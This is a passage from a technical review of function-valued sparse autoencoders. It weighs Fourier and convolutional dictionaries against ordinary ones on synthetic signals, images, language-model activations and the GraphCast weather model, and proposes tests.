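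Papyan and colleagues call this kind of matrix a convolutional dictionary. In the one above, 8 numbers determine all 32 entries. The saving grows with the size of the grid. On images of 32 × 32 pixels, 1,000 kernels produce 1,024,000 atoms.

The reduction holds for any linear operator, not only convolution, because on a fixed grid a function is a list of numbers and a linear operator between lists is a matrix. The functional representation hypothesis then becomes the linear one, with an atom for each pairing of a pattern and a place. It adds two restrictions: the atoms for one pattern share parameters, and the nonzero coefficients come in groups, with a few patterns active, each in a few places.

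Even after the reduction, the autoencoder can still reuse a pattern at every place and change the grid. Sampling a kernel's function on a finer grid produces a new matrix, whereas an ordinary matrix has no rule for doing this. But each signal is still a weighted sum of fixed vectors, so the autoencoder can't represent a concept that is beyond every linear dictionary on a given grid.

### Recovering known patterns

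Tolooshams and colleagues first tested their method on artificial signals built from known kernels. Each of 50,000 signals had 64 channels of 1,000 samples and contained one of five kernels, each 99 samples long. The autoencoder refined its codes over 50 steps, and the error in its kernels fell to zero. The test was easy because training started from a slightly noisy copy of the true kernels.

A harder test used ten kernels, each a cosine wave with between 1 and 10 cycles. Training started from kernels whose cosine similarity to the true ones was only 0.33. The researchers varied how many concepts were active in a signal and how often each one appeared:

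| Active concepts | Appearances of each | Active coefficients per receptive field | Final cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.19 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 2 | 1.39 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.38 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 16 | 4.75 | 0.56 |

Recovery gets worse as the signal becomes more crowded, as the uniqueness theory suggests. Tolooshams and colleagues add that repeating a concept hurts recovery more than adding a different one, because shifted copies of a smooth wave are easy to confuse. The scores in the fourth and fifth rows differ in that direction, but by less than the scores in each row varied between runs.

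With three active concepts that each appeared twice, they also compared the method with an ordinary sparse autoencoder:

| Signals | Ordinary autoencoder | Fourier, all frequencies | Fourier, 151 frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.868 | 0.863 | 0.882 |
| With added noise | 0.798 | 0.853 | 0.890 |

On clean signals, function-valued codes made almost no difference. They helped on noisy signals, most of all when the model could use only low frequencies, where all the true waves lay. It is hard to tell how reliable these differences are, because the printed standard deviations are as high as 0.66, which is impossible for five scores that cannot exceed 1. The deviations may be ten times too large, since the one for the starting score is printed as 0.210 here but 0.02 in the crowding test. If so, the scores on noisy signals were 0.798 ± 0.053 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.890 ± 0.066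 for the best Fourier version. That gap is suggestive, but it comes from only five runs.

### Moving digits and stable shapes

A moving digit shows most clearly how a code can record place. Tolooshams and colleagues placed handwritten digits on a 48 × 48 pixel canvas and moved each one in a straight line over 20 frames. Both autoencoders encoded every frame separately. The ordinary autoencoder kept switching to new concepts as the digit moved, while the Fourier version used almost exactly the same concepts from one frame to the next and changed only their maps.

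This result follows largely from the architecture. When an encoder uses convolutions, shifting the input by a whole number of pixels shifts each concept's map by the same amount and leaves the map's energy unchanged. The same concepts are therefore selected as active, provided the digit stays clear of the edges. A convolutional autoencoder has this property too. The test confirms that the code separates what is present from where it is, but not that the learned concepts are better.

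The next experiments asked whether the concepts change when the researcher allows more of them to be active at once. One measure was the Hoyer score, which describes how localized a pattern *v* with *d* entries is:

(√*d* − ‖*v*‖₁/‖*v*‖₂) / (√*d* − 1)

Here ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖*v*‖₂ is the length. A pattern with one nonzero pixel scores 1, and a pattern whose pixels all have the same absolute value scores 0. As the number of active concepts rose, the scores of the ordinary autoencoder's atoms shifted a lot, and many atoms began to look like noise. The Fourier version's scores changed little.

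Convolutional autoencoders fell in between, and their results depended on kernel size. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the median Hoyer score varied far less for the Fourier version with all frequencies than for any of four kernel sizes. The Fourier version also explained more of the variance at its best setting, 0.945 compared with 0.845 for the best convolutional version. This is the most useful comparison of the two designs on a fixed grid, because the convolutional autoencoder also has a map for each concept. Among the convolutional versions, those with wider kernels explained more of the variance but had less stable median scores. The Fourier version's kernels can span the whole image, which may explain its better reconstruction but does not explain its stability.

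A second measure favours the Fourier version by design. Tolooshams and colleagues counted how many of the concepts learned with 50 active at once reappeared, with a similarity of at least 0.7, when more could be active. For the Fourier version, they compared two kernels at every possible shift and kept the best match. For the ordinary version, they compared atoms only in place, reasoning that its atoms cannot move. The choice is defensible, but the best match over all shifts is never lower than the match in place. Allowing shifts for both models would show how much of the difference comes from the matching rule.

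In the ablations, the model no longer learned localized patterns when the researchers removed the limit on places but kept the limit on concepts. It still learned them when every concept could be active, but only in a few places. The localized patterns therefore depend mostly on domain sparsity, the limit on places, and convolutional sparse coding has long had a version of it.

### Fewer concepts, more coefficients

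Tolooshams and colleagues report that function-valued codes need far fewer concepts. On 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet photographs, the Fourier version reached a given *R*² with about a tenth as many concepts as an ordinary autoencoder. On whole CIFAR-10 images with 100 active concepts, its *R*² was 0.51, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary autoencoder.

But an active concept means different things in the two models. In an ordinary autoencoder it is one number. In the Fourier version it is a map with several nonzero values: about 3 of the 64 places in an 8 × 8 patch, and about 5 of the 1,024 places in a 32 × 32 image. Counting those values changes the comparison:

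| Images | Ordinary: active coefficients | Ordinary: *R*² | Fourier: active coefficients | Fourier: *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 25 | 0.80 | About 30 (10 concepts) | 0.62 |
| 8 × 8 | 50 | 0.93 | About 75 (25 concepts) | 0.83 |
| 32 × 32 | 50 | 0.18 | About 50 (10 concepts) | 0.19 |
| 32 × 32 | 500 | 0.58 | About 500 (100 concepts) | 0.51 |
| 32 × 32 | 1,000 | 0.72 | About 1,000 (200 concepts) | 0.62 |

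On small patches, the ordinary autoencoder does better with fewer coefficients. On larger images, the ordinary and functional autoencoders do equally well when codes are very sparse, and the ordinary one does better when they are not. The functional code doesn't save space either. Listing which 25 of 1,000 atoms are active takes about 165 bits, while listing 10 of 1,000 concepts and 3 of 64 places for each takes about 231 bits.

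The functional model therefore reduces the number of patterns a researcher has to learn and interpret, but its codes are no smaller. Tolooshams and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of sparsity are not equivalent and say they are comparing reusable concepts. This may be the right comparison for interpretability, since a person can label one edge detector more easily than a separate atom for each position of the edge. The comparison does not show that the functional model describes images more compactly.

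### Changing the grid

An ordinary autoencoder has no built-in way to process images with more pixels than those it was trained on. Tolooshams and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder and a Fourier version on handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, then tested both on enlarged images. They stretched the ordinary autoencoder's weights to the new size so that it could run. Its error rose sharply above 28 × 28, while the Fourier version's stayed low.

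In a similar test on artificial signals, a convolutional autoencoder found the right codes at the original resolution but failed at two and four times that resolution. It failed because a kernel with a fixed number of weights covers less of the signal as the resolution rises. Berner and colleagues recommend kernels that cover a fixed width of the signal, which should avoid the problem, so the failure is not evidence against convolution in general.

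Making the grid coarser is riskier because of aliasing, in which a fast wave sampled too rarely looks like a slow one. In another test, smooth kernels started with a cosine similarity of 0.67 to the true ones and finished at these values:

| | Every sample | Every 2nd | Every 4th | Every 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.975 | 0.952 | 0.910 | 0.845 |
| High frequencies removed first | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.987 |

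Removing high frequencies before discarding samples prevents aliasing, and recovery is then no worse. But this filtering would also erase concepts that consist of fine detail.

None of these tests required the model to represent detail missing from its training data. An enlarged digit has more pixels but no new strokes. Research on neural operators suggests this distinction matters. Several studies have reported zero-shot super-resolution, in which a model trained on a coarse grid works on a finer one without further training. *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators* (Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether such models could handle new frequencies and new grid spacings, and found that they failed at both. Training on several resolutions fixed the problem. *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* (2026)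 lists further failures, including Fourier neural operators that could not reproduce fluid motion at frequencies absent from the training data.

These results are consistent with the theory of neural operators, which does not guarantee that a model trained on one coarse grid is accurate on another. They also concern deep networks that predict physical systems. The autoencoder's decoder is a single linear layer and may be more robust, but it has not yet been tested on images with real detail beyond its training resolution.

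### Costs and shuffled pixels

A map for every concept takes time and memory to compute. Tolooshams and colleagues measured both on artificial inputs with 2,048 entries, about the size of a small language model's activation, using 24,000 concepts:

| | Ordinary autoencoder | Fourier, all frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Training, samples per second | 1,540 | 84 |
| Training memory | 1.12 GB | 21.63 GB |
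| Encoding and decoding, samples per second | 17,055 | 186 |

One argument for the Fourier autoencoder is that a fair comparison would hold reconstruction quality fixed instead of the number of concepts. On 16 × 16 patches, the Fourier version with 1,000 concepts processed 5,512 images per second in training, while an ordinary autoencoder with 10,000 concepts processed 11,308. Even if one Fourier concept replaces ten ordinary ones, the Fourier version trains about half as fast.

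Making the maps sparser does not speed up training, because the model computes every map in full before discarding most of it. Reducing the share of active places from 10% to 0.5% left the training speed unchanged. Neural operators in general have this problem. *Selection, Representation, and Execution in Sparse Fourier Neural Operators* (Ibrahim and Burger, 2026) describes a Fourier neural operator that ran more slowly than the standard one despite having 83% fewer parameters.

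The functional model also depends on its spatial assumption, which Tolooshams and colleagues tested by shuffling pixels. They applied one fixed random rearrangement to every CIFAR-10 image. This keeps all the information but destroys the relation between neighbouring pixels, so no pattern can recur at another place. An ordinary autoencoder was almost unaffected, since it treats pixels as an unordered list anyway. The Fourier version lost accuracy:

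| Images and frequencies | Active concepts | *R*² before | *R*² after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, low frequencies only | 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 8 × 8, all frequencies | 10 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 8 × 8, all frequencies | 200 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 32 × 32, all frequencies | 100 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 32 × 32, all frequencies | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Shuffling spreads an image's variation over all frequencies, so a model restricted to low frequencies can never recover it. A model with all frequencies available can compensate by using more concepts, though a gap remains on large images.

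The test also shows why counting concepts is misleading. On shuffled 32 × 32 images with 100 active concepts, the Fourier version still scored 0.37 against 0.23 for the ordinary one, although shuffling had left no spatial pattern to reuse. This lead is about half as large as the one on normal images, and that half must come from having more atoms to choose from and more coefficients per concept.

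### What an activation could be a function of

Applying the method to a language model requires treating its activations as functions on some domain. The simplest candidate is the list of entries in a single activation, numbered from 1 to a few thousand, but this is a poor choice because their order has no meaning. If someone rearranged the entries and adjusted the weights to match, the model would compute the same function. A single activation is therefore like a shuffled image, the case in which the functional model loses its advantage. Berner and colleagues similarly distinguish ordinary networks, which work on vectors indexed by whole numbers, from neural operators, which work on functions of real-valued coordinates. An activation is a vector of the first kind, with no values between its numbered entries.

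The domain could also be the concept's own value, such as the year, which leads back to representation manifolds. Token position is the most promising domain because tokens have a natural order and the same concept can appear at different points in a text.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders already use this domain in a minimal way. Researchers usually treat every token as a separate training example for a single dictionary, as *DLM-Scope* (2026) does for language models that fill in masked text. Running the autoencoder along a passage gives each concept a weight at every token, which is a function of position. In the language of convolutions, each kernel is one token wide. A wider kernel would let the concept's weight at one token contribute to the activations at the following tokens as well:

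*h*(*t*) = the sum over all concepts *c* of [*d_c*(0)*z_c*(*t*) + *d_c*(1)*z_c*(*t* − 1) + *d_c*(2)*z_c*(*t* − 2) + …]

An ordinary autoencoder keeps only the first term. Suppose a model marks the start of a quotation by writing one vector at the quotation mark and a different one at the next token. An ordinary dictionary needs two atoms and two active weights to represent this, while a dictionary of kernels two tokens wide needs one atom and one active weight. Function-valued codes would be useful in a language model to the extent that the model writes such fixed sequences.

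A convolutional code may not often do more than a vector dictionary, because it uses the same kernels at every position while the statistics of activations change along a text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of dimensions activations occupy rises steadily with position, which suggests that later tokens involve more concepts. Up to 80% of an activation's variance lay in the space spanned by the activations of the previous 500 tokens. Any 500 vectors would capture some of the variance, but activations are far more correlated than they would be if tokens were independent, as some autoencoders treat them. The paper therefore splits each activation into a part predicted from the context and a sparse remainder. Its predictor uses attention, which can draw on different earlier tokens in different texts, whereas a convolution always uses tokens at the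 same distances.

Domain sparsity is also a poor assumption for many concepts in text. "Is in French" may hold for every token of a passage, so a code that can be nonzero at only a few tokens cannot represent it directly. For such concepts, it is better to assume that the weight changes slowly across tokens.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, build that assumption into training. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level content and add a loss that compares neighbouring tokens. Let *uᵢ* be the high-level code of a token in passage *i*, and *vᵢ* the code of the token before it. For each passage in a batch, the main term is

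−log [exp(cos(*uᵢ*, *vᵢ*)) / the sum over all passages *j* of exp(cos(*uᵢ*, *vⱼ*))].

The loss is small when a token's code resembles its neighbour's more than it resembles codes from other passages. With two passages, the loss is about 0.37 if the code's cosine is 0.9 with its neighbour and 0.1 with the other passage, and 0.69 if the two cosines are equal. The comparison with other passages stops the model from making every code the same.

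These autoencoders were trained on Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B and compared with a version that had the same split but no temporal loss. On Gemma, the temporal loss reduced the largest jump in a high-level feature between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation, from an average of 0.15 to 0.10. Both versions explained 75% of the variance. Probes on the features learned with the temporal loss were better at identifying a text's subject and which passage a token came from, and about as good at identifying parts of speech. Replacing the temporal loss with a simple penalty on changes between neighbours removed much of the benefit. These autoencoders are still vector dictionaries with kernels one token wide, so a researcher can exploit token order through training alone.

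Discarding position even helps for some purposes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, averaged the activations of Qwen3.5-9B over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained autoencoders on the averages, so the features don't record where in a passage a concept occurs. In a random sample of features, 34.8% stood for high-level concepts, compared with 17.2% for a token-level autoencoder. After the researchers removed cue words such as "wait", one version still detected 66% of the passages in which the model reconsidered its plan, while the token-level autoencoders, including a temporal one, detected less than 5%. Another version, which learned to predict the neighbouring passage, was best at matching passages from the same document.

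### Weather models

Scientific models offer a more natural domain, because their activations belong to physical places. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, covers the globe with a mesh of 40,962 points and keeps an activation of 512 numbers at each one. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on these activations, with a single dictionary of 4,096 atoms shared by all points.

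The result was a map of the globe for each concept. One feature was active where there were tropical cyclones. Its F1 score was 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single entry of the activation. F1 balances missed cyclones against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast neither takes as input nor predicts. Strengthening or weakening the cyclone feature made the predicted storms stronger or weaker in a physically consistent way.

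Vector dictionaries can therefore already produce function-valued codes, which weakens the case for a new kind of autoencoder. The kernels are one mesh point wide, as they are one token wide in text. That width may be enough, because GraphCast passes information between neighbouring points, so an activation deep in the network already contains information about the points around it.

A more recent study suggests where wider kernels might help. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, followed 205 cyclones and compared each feature's map with the area of the storm. The best feature had a median F1 of 0.51 and the next three had between 0.15 and 0.20. To measure how widely the information was spread, they computed

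*N* = 1/(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …),

where *pᵢ* is feature *i*'s share of the total F1 score. *N* is 1 if a single feature has the whole score and 4 if four features share it equally. For cyclone position it was 18.5. Maps of the top four features all responded to storms, but they differed in extent and in how far they were displaced from the storm. In autoencoders trained with other seeds, different features led and the best score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51, but several features always shared the information.

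One explanation is that the dictionary splits a storm into parts, such as its centre and its edge, because each atom can describe only one mesh point. If so, a kernel covering a few hundred kilometres could represent the whole storm as one concept. Another explanation is that the features represent different physical properties. Two of the top four features rose where pressure was low and the other two did the opposite, which fits either explanation.

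The assumption that every place is alike also fails for weather. MacMillan and Ouellette found features that followed the structure of the mesh, in which some points have long-range connections and others do not. A kernel that is the same everywhere could not describe these features well. Storms of different sizes or orientations would also need separate kernels, since a convolution moves a pattern without resizing or rotating it.

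Other work on physical models handles position differently. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) averages another weather model's activations over space before looking for patterns, so it doesn't record where the patterns occur. *Self-Supervised Learning of Universal Latent Spaces for Operator Learning* (Mousavi, Lingsch and colleagues, 2026) divides a physical field into patches and stores each patch's position, size and average level separately. A nonlinear encoder then turns what is left into a vector that describes only the pattern's shape. The paper uses this method because a small, fixed set of linear components reconstructs moving patterns poorly. The same difficulty leads an ordinary dictionary to learn an atom for every position of a click. Directions in the paper's vector space were still useful, because a change found in one field carried over to unrelated fields.

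### A test on internal activations

GraphCast would be a good network for testing whether function-valued codes improve on ordinary ones. Researchers could train three autoencoders on the same layer: a standard one with kernels one mesh point wide, a convolutional one with wider kernels, and an operator version whose kernels are functions of distance on the globe. They would have to give all three the same number of active coefficients, counted over the whole map, and report each one's parameter count and training compute.

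The operator version should then reconstruct new activations at least as well with fewer concepts. If a storm is one concept, a single wide kernel should also identify cyclones better than the best narrow feature with every seed. Repeating the experiment with the activations assigned to random mesh points would show how much of any gain comes from spatial structure. As with the shuffled images, any gain that remains after the random assignment comes from extra atoms and coefficients.

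An intervention would test whether the model uses the code. If place and concept are separate, moving the storm's values to another part of the map should make GraphCast forecast a similar storm there, at least over ocean at a similar latitude. The right comparison is adding the narrow feature's vector at the same new points. If that works equally well, the wide kernel adds nothing that the model uses.

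Comparing the operator autoencoder with the convolutional one requires a model that runs at several resolutions, such as a neural operator for fluid flow. Researchers could train both on activations from a coarse grid and test them on a finer grid where the flow contains detail absent from the coarse one. They should stretch the convolutional kernels to match the finer grid, since otherwise the kernels would fail merely because they cover a smaller area.

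For a language model, the equivalent test varies the kernel's width in tokens while fixing the number of active coefficients per passage. It should compare wider kernels with an ordinary dictionary of width one and with a temporal autoencoder, which already uses token order at that width. If wider kernels reconstruct activations on held-out text better than both, and shuffling the tokens' activations within each passage removes the gain, the model represents some concepts as patterns that span several tokens. If a width of one does equally well, a function of position captures nothing beyond what the ordinary dictionary captures token by token.
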